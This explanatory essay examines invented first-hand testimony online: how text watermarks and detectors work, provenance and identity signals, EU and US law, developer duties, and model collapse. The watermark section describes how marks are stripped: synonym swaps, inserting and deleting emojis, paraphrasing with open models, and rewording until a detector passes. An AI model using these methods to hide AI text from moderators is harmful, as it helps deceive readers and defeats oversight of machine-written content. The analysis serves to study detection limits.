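The test also couldn't detect invented testimony. A language model picked out the claims to check, such as statistics and dates, and only claims that the checkers could clearly refute counted as errors. A stranger's made-up account of walking to the mailbox would not count, because nobody could refute it. Dolezal told 404 Media that AI might still be increasing the number of claims that nobody can check. First-hand accounts consist largely of such claims, so the study gives some support to Google's view of ordinary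 informational pages but very little to the idea that invented accounts do no harm.

### When readers lose little or even gain

Much of the human writing that AI text replaces wasn't written by a witness. The student who earned 50 cents for an article on hernia recovery hadn't had the operation, and a reader who gets accurate AI text instead may be better off. First-hand accounts are also the wrong source for some questions. Someone who wants to know when most patients can drive should prefer a figure based on 2,000 patients to five diaries, even if the diaries are independent.

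Summaries can even contain knowledge that no witness had. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a United Nations commission whose members each studied different populations. The commission's report combined their findings into a claim that no single member knew to be true until the report came out. Similarly, if one patient in 40 gets a rash from a dressing, most patients will never hear of another case, but a model that reads 400 accounts would find about ten. The summary has to give that number and link to the accounts to show how strong the evidence is, because "some users report a rash" could mean ten people or one.

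At the Irvine conference, Ted Mark suggested treating a model's output as a report of what some authority would say. A reader is justified in believing the output if the authority has made the claim and the reader has good reason to think the model's report is reliable. A summary of a surgeon's leaflet can meet both conditions, but an invented patient diary can't, because no patient made its claims. Tori Cotton argued at the same conference that chatbots may also reveal things people leave out of their more careful writing, because their training data include unguarded personal disclosures. A patient too embarrassed to ask about constipation on a forum might benefit from what others once admitted.

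AI can also help real witnesses to be heard. Dolezal and colleagues note that it could let people who aren't native speakers or have trouble writing take part online. Williams and Bayne discuss an example by Philip Nickel in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, but the request is his. They doubt that ordinary chatbot conversations work this way, since it's often unclear whom the chatbot would be speaking for. The example fits much better when a patient writes notes about her operation in Portuguese and has a model turn them into an English post. The account is hers, and she can answer questions about it.

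She does have to check the result. If the model adds a cheerful walk in the park that she never took, and her English is too poor to notice, part of her account is invented. She can reduce that risk by having another model translate the post back into Portuguese before publishing.

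## Whether watermarks, detectors and identity checks can pick out first-hand accounts

A recovery diary that a model translated from a patient's Portuguese notes can read just like one that the same model invented for a publisher. To treat the two differently, a ranking system needs a provenance signal, which is evidence of where a text came from. A watermark or a detector can suggest that a model chose the words. Signed metadata records which camera or program produced a file. An identity check shows that a person holds the account, and a purchase record shows that a reviewer paid for the product. None of these signals directly shows what readers of a recovery diary want to know, which is whether its author had the operation.

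### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that the holder of a secret key can detect. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which Google uses for its Gemini models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one at random. SynthID-Text changes only how that token is drawn.

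Suppose the model has written "By day four the wound felt less" and the next word could be "sore", "tender" or "painful". The software combines the last four tokens with the secret key to get a number called the seed. The seed gives every word in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1. These scores look like coin flips, but anyone with the key can reproduce them. The software then draws two candidates using the model's normal probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or picks one at random if they tie.

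That is a tournament with one round. With three rounds, the software draws eight candidates, pairs them off, and uses a new set of scores in each round until one word remains. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. A tournament that size would take over a billion draws per word, so a program can instead calculate its effect on the probabilities directly.

To check a text, the key holder recalculates the scores and averages them. This takes only the text and the key, not the model or the user's prompt.

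In the one-round version, words in unmarked text score 0.5 on average. When the two candidates are different words, the winner scores 0 only if both do, which happens one time in four, so winners average 0.75. When the software draws the same word twice, there is nothing to choose between and the average stays at 0.5. If $p_i$ is the probability of word $i$, then

$$\text{average score} = 0.5 + 0.25\left(1 - \sum_i p_i^2\right)$$

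The sum is the chance of drawing the same word twice. Two equally likely words give an average of 0.625, and the average approaches 0.75 as the number of good options grows.

*TextSeal* (2026), a paper on another watermark, gives a formula for how surprising a total score would be in unmarked text:

$$z = \frac{S - N\mu_0}{\sigma_0\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $S$ is the total score of $N$ words, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of one word's score in unmarked text, both 0.5 in this example. If the model had a completely free choice for each of 100 words, their scores would total about 75, so $z$ = (75 − 50) / 5 = 5. About one in 3.5 million unmarked passages of that length would score that high.

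If only a fifth of the words are free, the average drops to 0.55, and reaching the same $z$ takes 2,500 words. Real watermarks need less text than this because extra rounds get more evidence out of each word. But they still work only where the model has a choice of words, so an invented diary, which can be worded in many ways, is easier to mark than a table of drug doses.

The watermark doesn't make the writing worse. The seed changes with the preceding words, so the draw favors "sore" in one sentence and "tender" in another, and each comes up about as often as it would without the watermark. Google tested the effect on quality by sending some real Gemini queries to a watermarked model and others to an unwatermarked one. Over about 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down differed by 0.02% or less.

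### What editing does to the mark

Replacing a word removes its score and changes the seeds for the next four words, so a word keeps its score only if it and the four words before it are all left in place. If an editor replaces 10% of the words at random, about 59% of the scores survive ($0.9^5$), and if the editor replaces 25%, about 24% do. In the 100-word example, $z$ falls from 5 to about 3 after the lighter edit and to about 1.2 after the heavier one. A checker who accepts false alarms on 1% of unmarked texts needs a $z$ of about 2.3, so they would usually detect the mark after the lighter edit but not after the heavier one.

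OpenAI's tests of its own watermark, textGrain, show a similar drop. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), a Chinese-language interview with the method's first author, Li Xiang, gives results for passages of 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words. The detector caught 92% of the passages before editing, 66% after 10% of the words were swapped for synonyms, and 17% after 25% were swapped.

Aaronson, a computer scientist, proposed an early watermark of this kind at OpenAI in 2022, but the company's leaders decided not to use it, mostly because they feared losing customers. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, he lists several ways to remove a mark that are easier than using a thesaurus. One is to ask the model to put emojis between the words, then delete the emojis. The software chose each word using a seed that depended on the emojis, so the checker calculates different seeds once they are gone. Another is to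 have an open model, which anyone can run without a watermark, paraphrase the text. If paraphrasing costs as much as writing, this raises the cost of an invented diary from two cents to four.

Aaronson sees promise in marking the underlying ideas instead of the words, but cites a mathematical result suggesting that no watermark can be foolproof. Li expects textGrain mainly to catch people who paste AI text without changing it. Many spammers may do that as long as nobody punishes them.

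### Claude's watermark and who can check it

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text to comply with EU law. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the mark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point, and it carries no information about the user. It can't confirm that a person wrote a text or reveal that another company's model did. The evidence is weaker for short or factual passages.

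The watermark attaches only to words that Claude chooses, so proofreading leaves few traces, while a translation gets the full mark. The Portuguese-speaking patient's post would therefore carry the same kind of mark as an invented diary, even though she had the operation and wrote the notes herself. A diary that an English-speaking patient typed and Claude lightly corrected might carry no detectable mark.

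The number of models that support the watermark has grown quickly since August. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19, including several released before the announcement. On six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes settings such as temperature, which a publisher generating pages in bulk could easily do.

The tool for checking the watermark has been slower to arrive. Anthropic promised in August that a detection service would come "soon", and Aaronson understood that anyone would be able to use it. The service is still in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and schools, and to some companies that have to check their own output. Stellman (2026) noted on November 20, in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, that most people still couldn't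 test a text for the mark.

OpenAI has been more cautious. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which the company published on October 5, describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". OpenAI planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text by default in the EU within weeks, but elsewhere only if a business that uses its models turns the mark on. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that only approved researchers and expert organizations can apply to use the detector. With a target of 1% false positives, it caught about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones, but did much worse on mathematics.

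Li argues that if anyone could use a detector without limit, a spammer could reword a text and resubmit it until the mark disappeared. But a detector closed to the public doesn't help a forum moderator who wants to check a suspicious diary. Google has marked Gemini's text since 2024, according to the newsletter thezvi, and Aaronson says the company's tight limits on who can check for the mark have made it much less useful to academics.

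Mistral, a French developer, published a watermark and a new detector on December 2. Its *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports catching 91% to 95% of marked 256-token passages at a target false positive rate of 0.1%. SynthID-Text and textGrain did worse under the same conditions, though Mistral ran the comparison itself.

Each developer has its own key, so a platform would have to run every text through several detectors. If four detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts, independently of one another, together they would wrongly flag almost 4%. In a study of marking techniques, the European Commission (2026) set five requirements, including a shared way to detect text from any provider, and judged the existing techniques promising. Models that people run on their own computers are a bigger obstacle, because nobody can make those users keep the watermark switched on.

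A search engine would also need a much stricter threshold than researchers use. Among 100 billion unmarked pages, it would wrongly flag a billion at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 100 million at 0.1%. A threshold of $z = 5$ would reduce that to about 29,000, but many short posts couldn't reach it even if a model had written every word.

No search engine or social network has announced that it uses text watermarks in ranking. Google could do so most easily, since it holds the key to Gemini's watermark and already has copies of the pages in its index. The closest steps so far use other methods. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* notes that Substack has built in Pangram's detection software and that Snap has stopped promoting AI-generated video in its main feed.

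### What detectors can tell from style

Detectors such as Pangram don't need a watermark key, so they can also catch text from models that don't watermark their output. They might pick up on AI models' habits, for example their frequent use of the word "quietly", according to Anthropic. An explanation of Pangram quoted in a comment on Aaronson's post says that training a model to prefer some answers over others makes its writing easier to recognize. The hardest models to detect were GPT-2 and GPT-3, which mostly imitated the whole range of human writing.

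Detectors vary a lot in accuracy. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one. Of these, Pangram had near-zero rates of false positives and false negatives, even on text that "humanizer" programs had reworded to escape detection. It was the only one that could keep false positives to 0.5% without becoming less accurate. Those results are for the models of the time, and Dathathri and colleagues warn that detectors need regular retraining and may become less accurate as models write more like people. Detectors can also do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. Because companies sell detectors to the public, a spammer can keep rewording a text until it passes, which is the problem Li wants to avoid with textGrain.

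When most texts are human, even a detector with a low error rate can wrongly flag many of them. The Surfer detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles in Graphite's test and missed 0.6% of the articles GPT-4o had written, Axios reported. Suppose a site runs 10,000 texts through a detector with these error rates, and 1,000 of them are AI text. The detector catches 994 of the AI texts but also flags 378 of the 9,000 human ones, so about 28% of the texts it flags are human.

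| 10,000 texts | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flagged texts that are human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% AI text, Surfer's error rates | 994 | 378 | 28% |
| 1% AI text, same error rates | 99 | 416 | 81% |
| 50% AI text, same error rates | 4,970 | 210 | 4% |
| 10% AI text, false positives cut to 0.5% | 994 | 45 | 4% |
| 10% AI text, half of it reworded to escape | About 500 | 378 | 43% |

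So the same detector can be useful on a site full of AI text and unfair on a patient forum where hardly anyone uses AI. In the last row, people who know how to evade the detector drop out of the flagged group, while honest writers stay in it. A site that automatically demoted flagged texts would do the most damage to people who saw no reason to evade the detector. TextSeal's developers make a similar point about watermarks, saying that a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation.

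A more accurate detector would fix much of this, but it still wouldn't show whether a story was true. It would flag the patient who had a model translate her notes, but not the student who was paid 50 cents to write about hernia recovery.

### Evidence from how people publish

Google has also been looking beyond the text itself. *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected* (Montti, 2026) describes the company's research on why AI spam is getting harder to catch and why filters that judge content quality may no longer be enough.

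The way someone publishes can also provide evidence. A platform can learn little from one convincing diary of a hernia repair. If the same account also posts first-hand stories about a flood, a divorce and two cancers within a week, the platform has good reason to look more closely, however well the stories read. It could also compare posting times, payment details or the links between sites. Google's rule against scaled content already targets this kind of behavior.

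Such evidence depends on knowing which texts came from the same source. A publisher who posts each story from a new account leaves much less of it. Platforms therefore have a reason to limit how many accounts one person can open.

### Signed metadata

C2PA is a standard for recording where a file came from. A camera or program that supports it attaches a note about how it made the file and signs the note with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later changes the file without signing a new note, the check fails.

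Claude attaches such a note to supported image files, and Anthropic offers a free tool for reading it. The standard had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, but adoption was still uneven, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. OpenAI warns that uploading a file, resizing it or taking a screenshot can remove the notes, so it also adds a hidden watermark to its images.

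Most testimony is plain text, and a post that a patient types into a forum has no file to sign. C2PA could help if she adds a photo of her wound dressing, because a record signed by the camera is decent evidence that the photo didn't come from an image generator. The record can't show that the photo is of her body or that her story matches it. It may also include the time, place or device, which could identify someone who needs to stay anonymous, such as a nurse reporting on conditions at her hospital. If she removes the record, her photo has no more proof of origin than a fake.

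### Proof that an account belongs to a person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes a way for people to prove that they are human without giving their names. A trusted issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person and gives them one credential. When they open an account, their device uses cryptography to prove that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so websites can't combine their records to track someone. But each person's pseudonym on a given website stays the same, so the website can limit how many accounts they have.

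Requiring a credential to post would make invented testimony more expensive. Suppose people will rent out their credentials for $5 (a made-up price). If a publisher can post only one story with each credential, a story that cost two cents now costs $5.02. To break even on a place in the ranking worth $20, the publisher needs a one-in-four chance of winning it, up from one in a thousand. If the publisher can post 100 stories with one credential, the cost falls to seven cents each. Credentials therefore work best when the site also looks at what each account has posted.

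Checking that a user is human doesn't stop that user from lying under a pseudonym. Each of the Zurich researchers who deceived r/changemyview could have passed such a check and then pasted in the model's comments. A strict limit on accounts per person would have made it harder for them to play so many characters. After that experiment, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced in May 2025 that the site would use outside services to check that users were human, and that Reddit did not want to know their names.

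A light check, such as asking the user to unlock a phone with a fingerprint, shows that somebody is holding a device. That will slow automated accounts, but one person can own several phones. Stronger checks rely on identity documents or body scans, which some people lack and others have good reason to refuse. Adler and colleagues themselves list fair access, free expression and the power of issuers among the problems to solve. Someone hiding from a violent partner, or writing about an illegal abortion, has to trust that the cryptography works and that no official will misuse the issuer's records. Some will decide not to post, and this withdrawal is one of the losses that the checks are meant to prevent.

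Other schemes certify that a person wrote the text, not that the account is first-hand. ProudlyHuman certifies human authorship and ignores minor help from AI. A writer for The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) dictated an article, ran a spelling checker, and had Claude check facts and criticize the draft. The writer concluded that all of this would count as negligible under ProudlyHuman's standards. A patient who dictates her diary because sitting at a desk hurts should therefore pass, but so should a novelist who describes a hernia she never had.

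### Proof of purchase

A purchase record is the only signal in common use that concerns the experience itself. Amazon labels a review a verified purchase when its records show that the reviewer bought or used the product there and paid a price available to most shoppers. This makes fake reviews more expensive. If a seller spends $15 making, selling and shipping a gadget, each fake buyer costs about $15, or 750 times as much as a two-cent text.

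Sellers will pay for reviews even when the reviewer has to buy the product, if a good rating is worth enough. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied Facebook groups where Amazon sellers found people to buy their products, leave five-star reviews and get their money back. The purchases were real, so a "verified purchase" label on these reviews was accurate even though the sellers had paid for the praise.

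Even an accurate purchase record is weak evidence that a reviewer has used the product. Someone can review a washing machine on the day it arrives, while the most useful account may come from a person who bought it secondhand, has run it for two years and can't get a verified-purchase label. A store could improve on this by showing how long after the purchase each review appeared, or by inviting buyers to write again after a year.

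The equivalent for a recovery diary would be a hospital confirming that the author had a hernia repair. Personhood cryptography could in principle let a patient prove this one fact without giving her name. But her hospital would have to take part, and on a small forum, the date and type of a rare operation might be enough to identify her. For many other experiences, such as grief or harassment at work, often no institution has a record. If a record of harassment does exist, it may be held by the employer the victim is writing about.

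### What a ranking system could do with these signals

The simplest rule would be to demote every text with a watermark. Suppose a forum has 1,000 recovery diaries, of which 100 are invented. Half of the invented ones carry a detectable watermark because their publishers didn't remove it. So do 10% of the real ones, because some patients used a model to translate or rewrite their notes. The rule would then demote 50 invented diaries and 90 real ones. The numbers are made up, but the result doesn't depend on any detector error, because a model did choose the words in all 140 diaries.

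The mark is more useful when combined with the author's posting history. Suppose 60% of the marked invented diaries come from accounts that have described several unrelated ordeals in a month, compared with only 1% of the marked real ones. Demoting texts that meet both conditions would be much fairer, affecting about 30 invented diaries and one real one. But it would miss the other 70 invented diaries, including all those whose publishers had removed the mark. Most of the improvement comes from the posting history, so a platform with only the history might do nearly as well.

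A platform could also use the signals to choose which posts to investigate rather than which to demote. If a popular diary has a strong watermark, a moderator could ask the author whether a model translated it, or ask about something the diary leaves out. The editor of Dispatch did roughly this when a pitch from Margaux Blanchard looked odd. Such questioning takes a person's time, so it makes sense only for posts that many people are about to see. A publisher can also have a model answer the questions, but then has to keep each story consistent for as long as people keep asking.

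A site could rank a review higher if it comes with a purchase record or a signed photo. This is gentler than penalizing reviews without proof, but it still pushes them down, because places in a ranking are limited. If most reviewers can supply proof, those who can't will end up near the bottom, even though nobody has accused them of anything. That may be acceptable for reviews of washing machines. But with accounts of abuse in a care home, the people with the most to tell may be the ones who can't safely prove that they were there. To make room for their accounts, a site would have to keep some places that require no proof.

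## What model developers owe to the websites and readers downstream

A forum that accepts stories people can't prove will also let in more invented ones, and its moderators, often volunteers, will have to deal with them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell models that can write these invented stories. Leaving this work to the moderators seems unfair, but that doesn't settle what the developers should do, or whether someone else could do it better.

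### Three arguments for a duty, and the replies

The first argument is that invented text is like pollution because it harms people other than its publisher. A publisher pays two cents for an invented recovery diary, which burdens moderators, misleads readers who believe it and pushes a real patient's thread down a place in the ranking. Rao and Reiley estimated that e-mail spam cost Americans about 100 times what spammers earned worldwide. If the ratio for invented diaries were a tenth of that, a page that earned one cent would cost other people ten. Economists often recommend taxing pollution, but a tax on AI text would also fall on a patient who uses a model to translate her notes from Portuguese.

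The usual defense of developers is that users choose the misuse. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has taken both sides in a case against Rytr, whose AI writing service included a tool for generating reviews. In 2024 the FTC complained that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. Rytr settled by accepting a ban on offering any service for generating reviews. Under new leadership, the agency lifted the ban in December 2025. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* (2025) points out that the complaint never alleged that anyone had published one of the reviews. It also repeats an objection by the new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, that the same reasoning would condemn anyone who makes pencils, paper or printers.

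The pencil comparison suits a model that people download and run themselves better than it suits ChatGPT, because a pencil maker doesn't receive the request for a review or write it. The order says a toolmaker can be liable if it supplies deceptive marketing material, if its product is inherently deceptive, or if it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to deceive. So developers don't have to guarantee that nobody misuses a model, but they can't ignore clear signs that a customer is doing so. Awkwardly, this may make a developer who never looks for such signs safer from liability than one who does.

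The second argument is that developers profit from first-hand accounts. A model can describe the fourth day after a hernia repair because patients described it first, and answer engines still retrieve what patients write. But search engines and forums profit from those accounts too, and any one diary makes almost no difference to a model trained on billions of pages, so it is hard to say what a developer owes a particular patient. The argument works better for patients as a group, because a company that depends on their accounts has a special reason not to drive those patients away. That points toward measures that help the whole group, such as marking AI text and linking to sources.

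The third argument draws on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who proposed that the law should place the cost of accidents on whoever can prevent them most cheaply. If five developers could each build a system to mark AI text for $1 million, the total would be $5 million, compared with $20 million if 10,000 websites each spent $2,000 on detection. But a search engine could also act once on behalf of all those websites, and it already has data on each site's links and history.

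Which of them can act more cheaply depends on the kind of spam. Google can act against a site that publishes 10,000 recovery guides, whichever models wrote them, but not so easily against 1,000 invented patients spread over 1,000 forums. The developer may have received all 1,000 requests from a single account, so it probably has the best view of this kind of imitation. (Google, which makes Gemini and runs the largest search engine, can't pass the duty to anyone else in either case.)

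Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken all three arguments. A publisher doesn't need the best model available to invent a diary, so one that OpenAI bans can switch to an open-weight model and carry on. How much this matters depends on how much a safeguard burdens honest users. Banning an account that has produced 10,000 false reviews barely affects them, so it is worth doing even if most banned publishers switch. Refusing every request for a first-person illness story would frustrate novelists, nursing teachers and patients, while spammers would use other models.

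### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act separates providers, which develop AI systems and offer them under their own names, from deployers, which use the systems professionally. According to the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must mark AI output so that software can recognize it, and deployers must tell readers when AI has generated or altered certain texts on matters of public interest. The duties took effect on August 2, 2026, but providers had until December 2 to start marking the output of systems already on the market.

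| Rule | Who must comply | What they must do | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of AI systems, including open-source ones | Mark AI text, images, audio and video, and make them detectable | Grammar correction, translation, source code, models that aren't part of a system |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Professional users of AI systems | Label deepfakes and AI text on matters of public interest | Personal use, most product descriptions, text that a responsible editor has reviewed |
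| FTC rule on reviews | Businesses | Not create, sell or knowingly buy fake reviews | AI-assisted reviews by real customers, stories that don't promote or review a business |
| California AI Transparency Act | Providers with over a million monthly users | Disclose AI images, video and audio | Text |

In its guidelines on these duties, the European Commission (2026) interprets matters of public interest to include public health and consumer safety. One of its examples of a text that needs a label is an AI-altered lifestyle article that compares diets for a disease. An AI-written guide to hernia recovery on a commercial site would probably need one too. An invented patient's diary might, although the guidelines don't discuss personal stories. A washing machine review probably wouldn't, unless it dealt with safety.

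The rules are stricter for pictures and video than for text. If a realistic AI-generated influencer appears in a video testing a sponsored product, the deployer has to label the video, but a written review by the same invented influencer may not need a label. Realistic AI-generated videos of Holocaust scenes on social media must also be labeled. People who post for purely personal reasons are exempt, but someone who regularly earns money from such posts counts as a professional. This presumably includes the creators behind the invented Holocaust victims on Facebook.

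The exception for edited text applies only if someone with relevant knowledge reviews the substance, including the facts, and a person or company takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A spelling check isn't enough, and any substantial AI edit after the review cancels the exception. An editor who properly checked an invented diary would find that the patient didn't exist, so the exception shouldn't cover the diary. But the code of practice that accompanies Article 50 doesn't require publishers to record each review, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). A regulator might therefore find it hard to show that nobody had checked a particular diary.

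Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A page farm that takes in €20,000 a year could therefore be fined at most €600.

The code of practice, published in June 2026, sets out practical ways to comply. According to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July and 266 by November 18, including 103 that had signed the part for providers. The signatories include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. The list doesn't include xAI, which makes Grok, or DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show that their own methods are good enough.

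An early draft of the code would also have imposed firm obligations on signatories that supply only a model, not a finished system. Slaughter and May (2026) note that the final code makes these measures voluntary, in line with the Act. As a result, a company that releases an open-weight model may have no duty to mark output, even though a company that builds a writing tool on that model must mark the tool's output.

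American law deals less with AI text but comes closer to protecting first-hand accounts. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Announces Final Rule Banning Fake Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) describes a ban on reviews by people who don't exist or who never used the product, and on reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's experience. The ban applies whether a person or a language model wrote the review, so a real customer can still have a model tidy up her notes. A business that buys fake reviews is liable if it knew or should have known that they were fake.

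Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, according to Keller and Heckman. If one fake review in a million led to the maximum penalty, the expected penalty would be about five cents per review, more than the AI text costs. The FTC has started to enforce the rule. It announced warning letters to ten companies on December 22, 2025, the same day that Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported the end of the Rytr ban. In May 2026, the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, partly under this rule, according to Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule* (2026).

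The rule has little effect on an invented recovery diary that earns money only from the ads beside it, because the diary isn't a review. The rule is also hard to enforce against an anonymous seller abroad.

### Marking text and letting others check it

Google and Anthropic already watermark their models' text, and Claude's users can't turn the watermark off, as Barnes & Thornburg explain. OpenAI's watermark is on by default only in the EU, so a publisher in Texas can use its models to generate unmarked pages that people in Berlin will read.

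Claude's translations carry the full watermark, which is more than the law requires, since the guidelines list translation among the minor changes that don't need a mark. Anthropic could try to leave translations unmarked, but a publisher could then remove the mark from an invented diary by having Claude write it in Portuguese and translate it into English. It would be safer to keep marking translations and to tell websites clearly that a mark isn't evidence of an invented story.

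Short texts will often have no mark. The code requires watermarks only on text longer than 200 tokens, about 150 words, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026). Many product reviews and forum replies are shorter than that.

The guidelines say that detection must be available to people who may see the content, and that online platforms and search engines should be among those who benefit. But according to PLMJ, the code restricts less reliable methods, including watermark detection in ordinary text, to specialists. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups get free access without volume limits. The last category might include a patients' charity but not a volunteer who moderates a hernia forum.

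Developers could open their detectors to established forums and limit the number of checks per day, so that spammers would gain little. A moderator might need to check ten suspicious diaries a day, but a publisher who rewords each of 1,000 diaries until it passes would need thousands of checks.

By February 2, 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together, so that a website doesn't have to query each company separately. Freshfields lists several ways to do this, including a shared detector and a standard method for sending each query to the right company. Compatible detectors would help a small forum more than a company like Google, which can afford to build connections to a dozen detectors. Neither the Act nor the code requires search engines to use detection results in ranking. The guidelines only encourage platforms and search engines to preserve the marks and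 help people identify them.

### Acting on accounts that mass-produce pages

A developer can look for accounts that request invented testimony in bulk, even when each request seems innocent. In December 2024, Anthropic reported that Clio, its new tool for sorting large numbers of conversations by topic, had helped it find a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to generate spam for search engines. Anthropic removed the accounts because the pattern broke its rules, even though no single conversation did.

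The other published cases mostly concern propaganda. In August 2024, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that an Iranian operation had used to write articles for websites posing as American news outlets. Google reported in January 2025 that propaganda groups had used Gemini to draft and translate material. These cases show that developers can find coordinated use when they look for it, but they don't show how much developers miss.

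A developer could recognize a page farm by a combination of signs, such as hundreds of first-person reviews of different products, each with a new name, hometown and family, and instructions to avoid sounding like AI. Volume alone is a poor test, because a furniture store may need 5,000 product descriptions, and a nursing school may want 300 invented patients for its students to practice on. When the signs appear together, the developer could ask the customer what the texts are for, and close the account if the answer doesn't fit.

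Looking for such patterns also means analyzing private conversations. The patient who asks a model about constipation after surgery has good reason not to want employees reading her messages. Developers also agree not to keep some business customers' data, which limits what they can find later. Tools like Clio reduce the intrusion by grouping conversations automatically, so staff need to look closely only at the few groups that seem suspicious.

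### Declining to invent witnesses

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have rules that cover some of this. Anthropic's usage policy forbids deceptive content, including fake reviews. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids spam, deceit and impersonation. Google's policy of December 2024 forbids deceiving people by claiming that a human alone created AI content.

These rules are difficult for a model to apply because a novelist and a spammer can ask for the same diary. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude's honesty principles apply to its own sincere statements. Writing a character's diary isn't a lie by Claude, so the principles don't stop it from helping a novelist. Whether Claude should write a fake review depends instead on the likely harm to the review's readers.

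If a seller asks for 50 five-star reviews from 50 different customers, a model should decline, and it can offer to draft an email inviting real customers to write. If someone asks for a review of a washing machine and supplies no details, the model can ask how long they have had it and what went wrong, which a real owner can answer in a minute. The model should then use those answers and leave gaps where it has no information, instead of inventing a noisy spin cycle to make the review convincing.

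The same approach protects the patient with the Portuguese notes, who may not notice if the model adds something to her story. The developer has a stronger duty to her than to a spammer's readers, because the model itself would introduce the falsehood and she is relying on it to be accurate.

A spammer can still claim to be writing a novel, and the model usually can't check. But 800 requests from one account for 200-word appliance reviews, each described as a novel, give the developer a reason to examine the account. Refusals work best when the developer also watches for patterns like this.

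### Citing and paying witnesses

All three companies' chatbots can search the web and link to sources in their answers. Few readers click the links, so the wording around them matters too. "One patient on a hernia forum had swelling until day nine" shows that the claim rests on one person's account, while "Swelling may last nine days" doesn't.

Payment helps individual witnesses less. Reuters reported that Google pays about $60 million a year to license Reddit's content, less than half a cent for each of Reddit's roughly 17 billion posts and comments. Book authors did better in September 2025, when Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. But the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, so the settlement doesn't establish that developers must pay everyone whose writing they learn from.

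### Whether self-interest would be enough

Even without a duty to protect first-hand accounts, developers might do so if their own models depended on them. The best-known reason to think models do depend on them is model collapse, in which models get worse as they train on earlier models' output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) by training a small language model on Wikipedia text, training the next model on its output, and repeating the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

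When models train on the output of earlier models, rare details disappear first. Suppose one hernia patient in 50 mentions a numb patch, and each new model learns only from 100 accounts that the previous one generated. There is a 13% chance ($0.98^{100}$) that none of the first 100 accounts mentions a numb patch, in which case no later model can learn about it. If every model repeats the frequencies in its training data, the numb patch will eventually appear in all the accounts or in none, with a 98% chance of none.

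But this assumes that developers throw away the real accounts after the first round. Even in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, keeping 10% of the original data made the decline much smaller. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues examined what happens if developers keep everything, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). For a simple statistical model, let $e$ be the error after one round of training. After $n$ rounds, the error is

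$$\text{if each round replaces the old data: } n \cdot e$$

$$\text{if old data are kept: at most } e\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

After ten rounds, replacing the data multiplies the error by 10, while keeping the data multiplies it by at most 1.55. The second figure never exceeds 1.65, however many rounds follow, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. Experiments with language models, image models and models of molecules showed the same contrast. In the language experiment, the "real" data were children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, so the result depends on keeping the original data, whoever wrote them.

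Later work has qualified both findings. Joshua Kazdan and colleagues (2024) considered developers who keep all their data but can train on only a fixed amount each time. Errors rose more than in Gerstgrasser's version but then leveled off. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed mathematically that if even one training example in 1,000 is synthetic and poor enough, adding more data can eventually stop helping. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argued that many of the gloomier forecasts assume things developers don't do, such as discarding their real data. Developers also filter the data they collect and deliberately train on some synthetic text.

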